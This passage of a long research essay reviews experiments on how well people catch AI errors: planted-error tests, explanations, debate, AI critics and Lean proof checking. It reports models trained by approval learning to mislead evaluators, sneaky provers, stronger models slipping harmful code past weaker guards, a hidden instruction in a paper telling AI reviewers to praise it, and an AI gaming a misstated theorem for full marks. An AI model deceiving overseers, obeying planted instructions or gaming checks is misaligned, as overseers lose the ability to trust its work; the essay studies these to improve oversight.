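The specification did best on both counts, so its higher detection rate wasn't just due to participants rejecting more answers. However, it also took the most time, and each design had its own questions, some of which may have been easier than others. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. That may explain why participants did worst with the flowchart, which emphasized the process but hid how the agent had carried out each step.

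In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the agent's full record. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the rest.

People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the original.

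Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers participants caught, but the averages they do report fit only one set of counts, in which participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because participants rejected none of the right answers with it, compared with two with the original. The results show no improvement in detecting wrong answers, though twelve participants are too few to rule one out.

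One likely reason is that the new display drew on the agent's own account. If the agent's record wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick next to that requirement. A reader who relied on the ticks was checking the agent's answer against the agent's own mistake. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and miss errors elsewhere. Several worried that they couldn't tell what the agent had failed to look at.

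### Explanations that make mistakes harder to see

Researchers had hoped for years that people would notice an AI system's mistakes more easily if they could see how it worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from one of several statistical models. The models all made the same predictions, but some used fewer facts about an apartment, and only some participants could see how their model calculated a price.

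In one experiment, people who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in. Speith and colleagues' list of abilities ranks predicting a system's output above judging whether an output is adequate. So someone can understand an AI system better, in one real sense, and still catch fewer of its errors.

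Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations often disappoint because they improve a person's decisions only to the extent that they let her verify the AI system's answer, and most don't. They give the example of a maze. If an AI system says only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze herself to check. If the system also draws the route, she can check it in a few seconds by following it. She can then accept the routes that work and solve the other mazes herself, so the two together may do better than either alone, even if the system is the weaker of the two.

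Most explanations that researchers have tested instead show which features influenced the system, for example by highlighting the words that led it to classify a film review as positive. Fok and Weld describe a review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The system highlights the praise and wrongly classifies the review as positive. The highlighted words are positive, so a reader who checks only those finds nothing wrong. Fok and Weld call this "plausible but wrong". Readers also sometimes reject a right answer because the system reached it for a bad reason.

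A review covered 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, including the one on apartment prices. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. The combination did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the system's answer and how confident it was.

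The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and they describe verifiability as a matter of degree. The evidence would be more convincing if someone classified the explanations before running the experiments, and Fok and Weld propose such a test. If the question is which of a maze's three exits is nearest, they predict that showing a route to one exit shouldn't help, because the reader can't tell whether another is shorter, but showing routes to all three should. This may be why the green ticks did so little for people checking the web agent, which documented the path it had taken but not the alternatives they needed to know about.

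Verification can also be too much work to be worthwhile. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI system's answer about a text by reading the text or by working through the system's summary and explanation. Both were about equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer. Helena Vasconcelos, whose research the article covers, says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

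Fok and Weld also have a nice example of how little perfect detection can be worth. Avery and Blake sort pictures into 1,000 categories with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognise with certainty when it is right. On their own, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Whenever the system is wrong, they have to do the work themselves, so their results are

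Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Both would get full marks on a test with planted errors, with no false alarms. The 27-point difference comes from what each can do after rejecting the system's answer, which such a test doesn't measure.

Later experiments used explanations written by language models, which are fluent and often sound like an expert's reasoning. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 early-stage innovations. The group included 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

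According to Wright's news article on the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the recommendation alone improved the evaluators' decisions, measured against the verdicts of an independent expert panel. Adding an explanation made them follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially willing to follow recommendations to reject proposals, including ones the panel would have let through.

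The researchers call it a "productive override" when a person identifies a flawed recommendation and doesn't follow it. This combines detection with action, much like the product of h and r. They conclude that written explanations make productive overrides rarer, because evaluators rely on the persuasive text instead of doing their own checking.

In this experiment, an error means a disagreement with the panel about which ideas are promising, and experts can be wrong about that too. Evaluators also could not have verified a recommendation by reading the explanation, because nothing in a proposal establishes whether it will succeed. The result therefore fits Fok and Weld's theory, and it may not apply to a drug trial, where the committee can look up how many patients were in each group.

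Other recent studies have found similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made classification decisions with explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. The explanations, however persuasive, did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with showing only the AI system's prediction. The more persuasive ones may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. DHInsights (2026), a digital health site, reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions. Adding explanations to the AI system's prediction could also do more harm than good in some situations in that study.

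These explanations may not have produced any understanding, as Buijsman says of earlier ones, so the results don't show that understanding is useless for catching errors. They do mean that an organisation can't assume its reviewers will catch more errors because the AI system now explains itself. The organisation can test this by planting the same errors in work reviewed with and without the explanations, then comparing both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

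### How the choice of errors sets the score

The six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were all in short programs of a similar type and passed the same kind of check, but participants' success with them varied greatly.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
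| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, even if another was made earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
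| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

An examiner who happened to choose the last three would report that these programmers catch 57% of silent defects, compared with 22% for the first three. The participants couldn't have told the examiner which test was harder, because they were about equally confident on all the tasks. The researchers couldn't have either, as they say the differences hadn't shown up when they tried out the tasks beforehand.

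In hindsight, a plausible explanation is that most people know a refund should lower a bill, so they have a prediction to compare with the result, while many would never think to ask whether a class that ends at ten overlaps with one that starts at ten. The program's answer to that question depends only on whether it uses "less than" or "less than or equal to".

Whether a defect was fixed depended more on which defect it was than on the programmer's skill. The odds of a fix, meaning the number of defects fixed for each one not fixed, were 9 to 3 for the refund defect and 1 to 11 for the back-to-back classes, a 33-fold difference. The odds were about 4 to 3 for advanced programmers and about 1 to 5 for beginners, only about a 7-fold difference.

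Designers of school exams have the same difficulty with hard and easy questions, and one of their tools is the Rasch model. In its simplest form, it says that

odds of success = skill of the person ÷ difficulty of the item.

If we apply this model to the programming study, a beginner should fix the refund defect about 48% of the time, and an advanced programmer should fix the back-to-back defect about 16% of the time. These figures are rough because at most 12 people encountered each defect and the model may not fit. But they show how a test could rank a beginner well above an advanced programmer if the two were given different errors.

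This limits the claim that a planted-error score is the best single measure of the understanding that oversight needs. The score should still show which readers are better if they all get the same errors under the same conditions and there are enough errors. But a pass mark isn't enough by itself, because a rule such as "Reviewers must catch 80% of planted errors" can be strict or lenient depending on who plants them. A company that wants its reviewers to pass can choose easy errors like the missing refund.

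The obvious reply is that tests of understanding have the same weakness. Questions about how a program works can be easy or hard too, and Shen and Tamkin had to try out and select theirs. That is true, but someone who writes questions about a subject can at least look at the subject and see what it covers. Someone who plants errors to test overseers has to know what mistakes the AI system will make, and in what proportions. If w is the share of real errors that are of a given kind, and h is the reader's detection rate for that kind, her overall detection rate is

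h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Suppose the system makes only two kinds of error, and the reader catches 8% of errors like the back-to-back classes and 75% of errors like the missing refund. If nine in ten of the system's real errors are like the refund, she catches 68% of them. If nine in ten are like the back-to-back classes, she catches 15%, though her understanding is the same. A new version of the AI system could move her from one rate to the other overnight, and testing her on an old set of planted errors wouldn't reveal the change.

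Harder errors don't always make a better test. Only one person in twelve fixed the back-to-back defect, so a test of defects like that would give almost everyone a score near zero and reveal little about the differences between them. In the Rasch model, an error gives the most information about a reader who has an even chance of catching it. The errors that best measure people's ability are therefore not always the ones a hospital should worry about most, and a test that serves both purposes needs some of each kind, scored separately.

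Testing readers on the system's real mistakes avoids having to guess which kinds it makes and how often. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this with their agent's answers to published questions for which they already had the right answers. A long program or an original proof has no answer key, so an examiner can use only errors that somebody has already found, and the test will leave out mistakes that every reader missed. A reader will probably catch a larger share of the errors on such a test than she does at work, and the examiner cannot easily find out how much larger.

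## Experiments in which the AI outperforms the person checking it

As AI systems improve, the mistakes that every reader misses may become a larger share of the total. If a system knows the subject better than its reader does, its remaining errors will tend to be in places where the reader has no expectation of her own to check the text against. Detection rates should then fall as AI work moves beyond what its readers know. A planted-error test would either show that nobody is fit to oversee the work or test people on easier errors than the ones that matter.

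Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight well when training AI systems. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues shifted the concern from limited human time to limited human ability, defining it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

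To measure how well people detect an AI system's errors, an experimenter has to know which answers are wrong, but the participants must not be able to work this out easily. Researchers usually arrange this by putting the participants at a disadvantage. They ask non-experts about questions that experts have settled, let the AI system read a text that the participants can't see, or set a time limit too short for working out the answer. The AI system then outperforms the person checking it, but the researchers can still compare each person's verdict with the known answer.

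### Training on approval

People can get worse at catching an AI system's errors even when the system hasn't become more capable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge outputs from AI models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which an AI system learns to produce outputs that people approve of.

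Thirty-five freelancers, all experienced readers, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the AI model's choice and its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

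The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people much more likely to accept wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, while the table gives the detection rate, which is the share they did not accept.

| Task and training signal | Detected before training | Detected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
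| Reading questions, trained on general user preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, trained on simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

In the first row's setup, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the fall. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. People's skills hadn't changed either, but the errors had, as one would expect if approval rewards work that looks right.

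The models in the experiment were small, and the programming model didn't train on human approval, because there were too few ratings. Instead, it was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled how the students checked programs in a pilot study. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so we can't tell whether people who understood more were harder to fool.

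### Solutions that are easier to check

Making an AI system better can also make it harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for getting the right final answer to grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

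Their remedy, checkability training, repeats a cycle with two AI models:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns one for wrong solutions that do.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the latest solutions included, and the cycle restarts.

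By the end of this training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before it, and the model solved more problems than it had then. It solved fewer than a model trained only for right answers, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became subtler, and people seemed to get worse at judging them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last finding comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

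They call an output legible if people can understand it well enough to spot any errors in it. This definition takes the view that understanding means catching mistakes and applies it to the text instead of the reader. Legibility is a sensible goal for a text. A reader can check a legible solution without needing to learn anything about how the AI system found it, provided that every step is there.

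These results weaken the objection, because a wider gap in ability doesn't have to lower the detection rate if the AI system writes for its readers. But the time limit created most of the gap, since the contractors could presumably have solved grade-school problems themselves with a few more minutes. The training also needed the right answer to every problem to decide which solutions to reward.

### People against a stronger model

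In the next experiment, the people did know less than the AI system. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from more than 420 people with answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that is already well behind the strongest ones. The questions covered expert knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time.

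Questions that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too, which limited how many of its errors people could catch. The model was wrong on about 31% of questions. People got roughly 29% of those right (8.9% of all questions), compared with about 60% of the questions the model got right. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, people would have been right about half the time in both groups.

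The participants answered the questions themselves instead of judging the model's answers, so these figures aren't detection rates. But they do show that an independent second opinion adds little when it is the weaker one. Choosing the better answer every time would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. When Xu and colleagues used confidence ratings to decide whose answer to take, accuracy rose to only 69.3%, largely because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong.

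The gap also varied with the subject. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 68% and the human majority 44%. On one set of questions about deception, people did slightly better (83.3% against 81.7%, a difference of one question in 60). An overseer may be far behind an AI system in chemistry but level with it at detecting lies, so an average over all subjects is a poor guide to any one of them.

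Studying how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an AI and its overseer grows requires many overseers and many systems, which is expensive with people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used AI models for both. A weaker model played the guard and a stronger one tried to get past it, in games such as hiding a harmful change in a program. The paper rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one chess players use, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

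The guards' success generally fell as the gap grew. At a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% for judging a debate, where guessing gives 50%, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. These estimates assume the use of models of intermediate strength, each supervising the next.

Their theory includes an exception. On some tasks, extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. If checking a piece of work is that simple and the overseer has already mastered it, a smarter AI system gains no advantage. The exception covers confirming that a summary copied two group sizes correctly, but probably not judging whether a research plan is wise.

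### Critics and debaters

The most common reply to the objection is that a person who can't find a flaw alone may still recognise it when an AI system points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this early on in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers had to list every flaw they could find. Some summaries came from a person who had deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw and noted what it was.

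For half of the reviews, the reviewer also saw up to eight criticisms written by an AI model. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with these criticisms and 27% without them (the standard error is about five points for each figure). Reviewers' own criticisms were about as accurate with help as without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of them valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't.

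In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared AI critics with human reviewers at finding bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They could run the programs and spent about fifty minutes on each. AI critics, including one that the researchers had trained for this purpose, caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

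The researchers looked into why the contractors did worse. Their impression was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and faced some hard bugs, in that order of importance. If that is right, the gap came partly from how much the contractors checked and partly from what they understood.

McAleese and colleagues found that an AI critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more of them. Contractors who started from the critic's review caught more of the serious problems than contractors working alone, but no more than the critic alone. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic.

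Another approach is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The debaters do part of the judge's work, because each looks for conflicts between the other's claims and the facts, and tells the judge that the claim is at fault. The judge also knows from the start that one side is wrong.

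*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people, using ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't rise when participants instead questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

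The rise is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 92 people, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. They did worse than chance at first, partly because Carro and colleagues wanted about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. A debate that only confused everyone into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. If all 92 had guessed, there would have been about a one in eleven chance of at least 53 being right.

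Two other groups read debates and answered again before discussing the question with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, which is hard to explain by guessing. So debate probably helps non-experts, but they still answered wrong about two times in five.

Carro and colleagues also tried something closer to a test of understanding. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. Some participants were then asked about a different claim, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners were in service could work out the answer. In this condition, 58% chose correctly, compared with 51% before the debate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a real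 difference might only mean that people had learned one useful fact.

Participants' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. An organisation could accept only the confident verdicts, but it would have to send most verdicts elsewhere. In the study of programmers who missed silent defects, confidence barely predicted success. The difference may be that hearing both sides gives people some sense of how hard the question is.

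Much of the recent research replaces the human judge with a weaker AI model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that working through a disagreement together gave such judges better results than debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to help weaker models score stronger ones. But when Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. If people and models respond so differently to the same arguments, experiments with AI judges are weak evidence about human overseers, and this applies to the discouraging results from Engels and colleagues as much as to the encouraging ones.

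### Whose detection rate it is

When a reviewer finds 45% of planted flaws with help and 27% without, the 45% belongs to the reviewer and the critic together. Suppose the critic points out a share k of the errors, the reader accepts a share a of its valid criticisms, and she finds a share g of the remaining errors by herself. Together they detect

h = k·a + (1 − k·a)·g.

Say the critic points out 80% of the errors, the reader accepts 90% of its valid criticisms and she finds 10% of the rest. Then h is about 75%. If she becomes twice as good at finding errors by herself, h rises only to about 78%. If she accepts only half of the valid criticisms, it drops to 46%. (These numbers are invented.)

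The team's score therefore depends mostly on the critic, and then on whether the reader believes it. She would score highest by believing everything the critic reports, which would raise h to 82% but also lead her to accept every error the critic had imagined as real. So a planted-error test of a reader with an AI critic rewards deference unless it also counts false alarms.

A better test of the person would include false criticisms. If a critic wrongly tells the hospital committee that the group sizes are swapped, the statistician can look at the two-to-one split and reject the complaint. The accountant can see that the percentages add up, but that doesn't prove the sizes are right. The chair will agree with the critic, as he agreed with the summary. The three respond differently because their understanding differs, and the test would measure that understanding at the point where the hospital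 still relies on it.

Saunders and colleagues assume that this remaining job is easier, and give the example that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. This is often true, and the contractors' lower rate of false complaints suggests that people help by filtering what a critic reports. But a criticism may depend on knowledge the reader doesn't have, and McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to verify obscure claims.

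More recent evidence from Xu and colleagues is less encouraging. They picked the 191 questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7% alone. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the model's suggestion was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong. The help raised accuracy mainly by getting people to agree with the model.

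Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into parts and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on questions about deception. They attribute the lack of improvement to the parts, which asked what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI system in it was deceiving anyone. People had done relatively well on the deception questions when they saw them whole, so the model's choice of parts left out something they were good at noticing.

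A critic may also leave things out. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into criticisms. A reader with no understanding of the subject can judge the criticisms she gets, up to a point, but she can't notice that one is missing.

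So the person's own understanding matters even when it adds little to the average score. If a critic and the system it checks share a blind spot, k is zero for that kind of error and the outcome depends entirely on g. Errors planted without regard to the critic's weaknesses will rarely reveal this. McAleese and colleagues partly addressed the problem by asking for bugs that the critic sometimes missed. An examiner who wants to measure the person's contribution could plant only errors that the critic always misses.

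### Work without an answer key

All of these experiments had an answer key, even if only the experimenters could see it, but no answer key exists for work beyond every expert. Without one, an examiner has three separate problems, which affect a planted-error test to different degrees.

An examiner can plant an error in a proof without knowing that the proof is right, for example by reversing an inequality halfway through. But if she doesn't understand the proof, she may not know whether the change matters, since a later step might work either way. She can also plant only the kinds of error she can think of. McAleese and colleagues admit that their planted bugs differed a good deal from the errors that AI models make naturally, even though the programs were short and the contractors could understand them. The natural errors they collected were realistic, but a person had already caught each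 one, and they tended to be easier to spot.

An AI system could plant the errors. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle, realistic errors, and the sneaky solutions in the maths experiment contained errors of this kind. But the experimenters knew which solutions were wrong because they had the answers. When nobody has the answers, the examiner has to trust that the AI system planted an error and that the error resembles those it makes by accident.

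False alarms are harder to count than misses. To count them, an examiner needs outputs known to contain no errors, and nobody can confirm that when the work is beyond every expert. If a reader objects to a line that the examiner did not alter, she may be wrong, or she may have found a real error that everyone else missed, and the test would count both as false alarms.

The real errors can't be counted at all, so nobody can tell whether a reader who catches 80% of the planted ones also catches 80% of the others. There is a partial remedy. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Similarly, if one reader finds 10 errors in a long program, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, we can estimate the total as

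10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20.

The two readers have found 14 different errors, so about 6 remain. But this assumes that either reader could have found any of the errors. If the program contains 15 more that neither reader could ever notice, the estimated total is still 20, when the true number is 35. So the method can estimate how many errors readers miss through bad luck or inattention, but not how many they miss because the work is beyond them, which are the errors the objection is about.

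AI critics can find some errors that human reviewers have missed. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When other reviewers looked at flawless-rated answers without a critic, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the critic had picked out the suspicious cases first. In the other 76% of cases, recognising that the critic hadn't found a serious problem took someone who could judge the answer.

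Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only after the review, as when patients develop a side effect that a summary had ruled out or a mathematician finds a counterexample. An organisation that keeps its reviewers' verdicts can then check who had doubts. Software can also verify a proof that nobody has read, if somebody translates it into a suitable formal language. Both methods provide answers for only some of the work, and reviewers' scores on that part may be a poor guide to how well they judged the rest.

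The objection is plausible and partly confirmed, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle it for people. Wen and colleagues show that people can lose much of their ability to catch errors without the AI system becoming more capable. Xu and colleagues show that people do worst on the questions that a stronger model gets wrong. Neither experiment tests the same people on the same kind of work with a series of increasingly capable systems, as Engels and colleagues did with AI overseers.

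None of these experiments gave participants a separate test of understanding either. They recorded whether people judged an answer correctly and, at most, how confident they were and what they believed beforehand. We therefore don't know whether people who can explain a subject and apply it to new cases keep catching errors for longer as AI systems improve, or fall behind almost as soon as everyone else. If they do keep catching errors for longer, that would justify training people to understand work they can't produce. Otherwise, there would be little reason to prefer the statistician to the accountant once a critic is good enough to serve both.

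Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer still. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on overseeing AI is mostly conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, scored by proxy measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight method such as debate in production. Its researchers also know of no work on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. A critic may be enough to keep a reviewer useful when she has fifty minutes for each short program, as the OpenAI contractors had, but nobody has measured what happens when she has fifty minutes for a thousand programs.

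## Errors caught without understanding the content

A reviewer with fifty minutes for a thousand programs would probably stop reading them and run their tests instead. She would catch every program that fails a test, without knowing what any of them is for. The accountant on the hospital committee caught the swapped group sizes in a similar way, by checking a percentage. If people can catch most errors this way, a good score on a planted-error test is poor evidence of understanding, and an employer might reasonably ask why overseers need to understand anything. The answer depends on which errors they would miss without understanding.

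### Signs that anyone can check

Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, describes in *‘Give this paper a good review’* how Nick Brown found a sentence hidden in a paper's graph. It was written in tiny letters that matched the graph's colour, and it instructed any AI system reviewing the paper to praise it. Brown was looking for hidden instructions and didn't need to follow the paper's argument to find one.

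Made-up references are a more common problem. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, Retraction Watch reports. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A reader can catch such an error by searching for the title, but few people seem to have done so. According to R&D World, the flagged papers included 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none of them because of the references. In the formula h = u·c·b, u is 1 because every reader predicts that a cited paper exists, but hardly anybody makes the comparison.

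A person can catch an error without understanding the content when the error conflicts with something they can look up, calculate or run. A made-up reference is missing from the library catalogue, a wrong total doesn't match its column of figures, and a failing program doesn't produce the result written into its test. But a catalogue search won't reveal that an AI system has cited a real paper for something the paper doesn't show. Citations of retracted papers fall in between, because nothing in the text of an answer shows that a paper has been retracted, though a reader who opens the paper can see it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu and his colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers, and its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

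Developers can also run such checks automatically before anyone reads the output. Most of the errors that still reach a reader will then have no surface sign.

### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians have gone furthest in checking without understanding, using programs called proof assistants. One is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, Lean uses a correspondence between logic and programming, in which a mathematical statement is like a type of data and a proof is like a program that produces something of that type. A computer can therefore check a proof by checking that the program has the expected type.

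Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A formal proof goes roughly like this:

1. a is even, so a = 2j for some whole number j.
2. b is even, so b = 2k for some whole number k.
3. So a + b = 2j + 2k.
4. So a + b = 2(j + k).
5. So a + b is twice a whole number, which is the definition of even.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. Steps 1, 2 and 5 use the definition of "even", step 3 substitutes equals for equals, and step 4 uses a law of arithmetic that Lean's users have already proved. If the author had written 2jk in step 4, the kernel would reject the proof because no rule allows that step, and nobody would have to understand why the theorem is true to catch the error.

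This kind of checking catches the faulty argument about multiples of 3 that undergraduates struggled to judge. The argument begins "let n = 3k", which Lean would reject because the theorem's only assumption is about n², not n.

Proof assistants have also verified proofs that experts could not. Referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify the whole proof. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean's users and others in the field to check one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough, and they confirmed it half a year later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. Axiom says it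 found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way. All were minor and correctable, but the papers' referees had presumably missed them.

Lean has had bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Users also need to check that a proof doesn't use extra axioms or the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. With these precautions, a wrong step is very unlikely to get through.

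### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose an AI system can't get Lean to accept the argument about multiples of 3, so it swaps the two halves of the theorem to read "if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is a multiple of 3". Lean now accepts the same argument. Anyone who checks only whether Lean accepted the proof will believe that the original theorem has a proof.

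A misstatement can also make a theorem empty. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Huajian Xin reported a wrong premise in miniF2F, a collection of problems that researchers use to test AI systems. The premise should have been that 3n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. From this it follows that n leaves a remainder of 8. (Multiply by 4: 12n then leaves the same remainder as 8, and 12n is 11n + n.) In Lean's notation, where % gives the remainder, the theorem is roughly

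(3 * n) % 11 = 2 → n % 11 = 8.

Now suppose that whoever types it in swaps the 2 and the 11:

(3 * n) % 2 = 11 → n % 11 = 8.

Dividing by 2 never leaves a remainder of 11, so no number satisfies the premise. In logic, any claim about all the members of an empty group is true, so showing that the premise is impossible is enough to prove the claim. The same proof would also show that n leaves a remainder of 5. An AI system that submitted this proof would get full marks without solving the problem.

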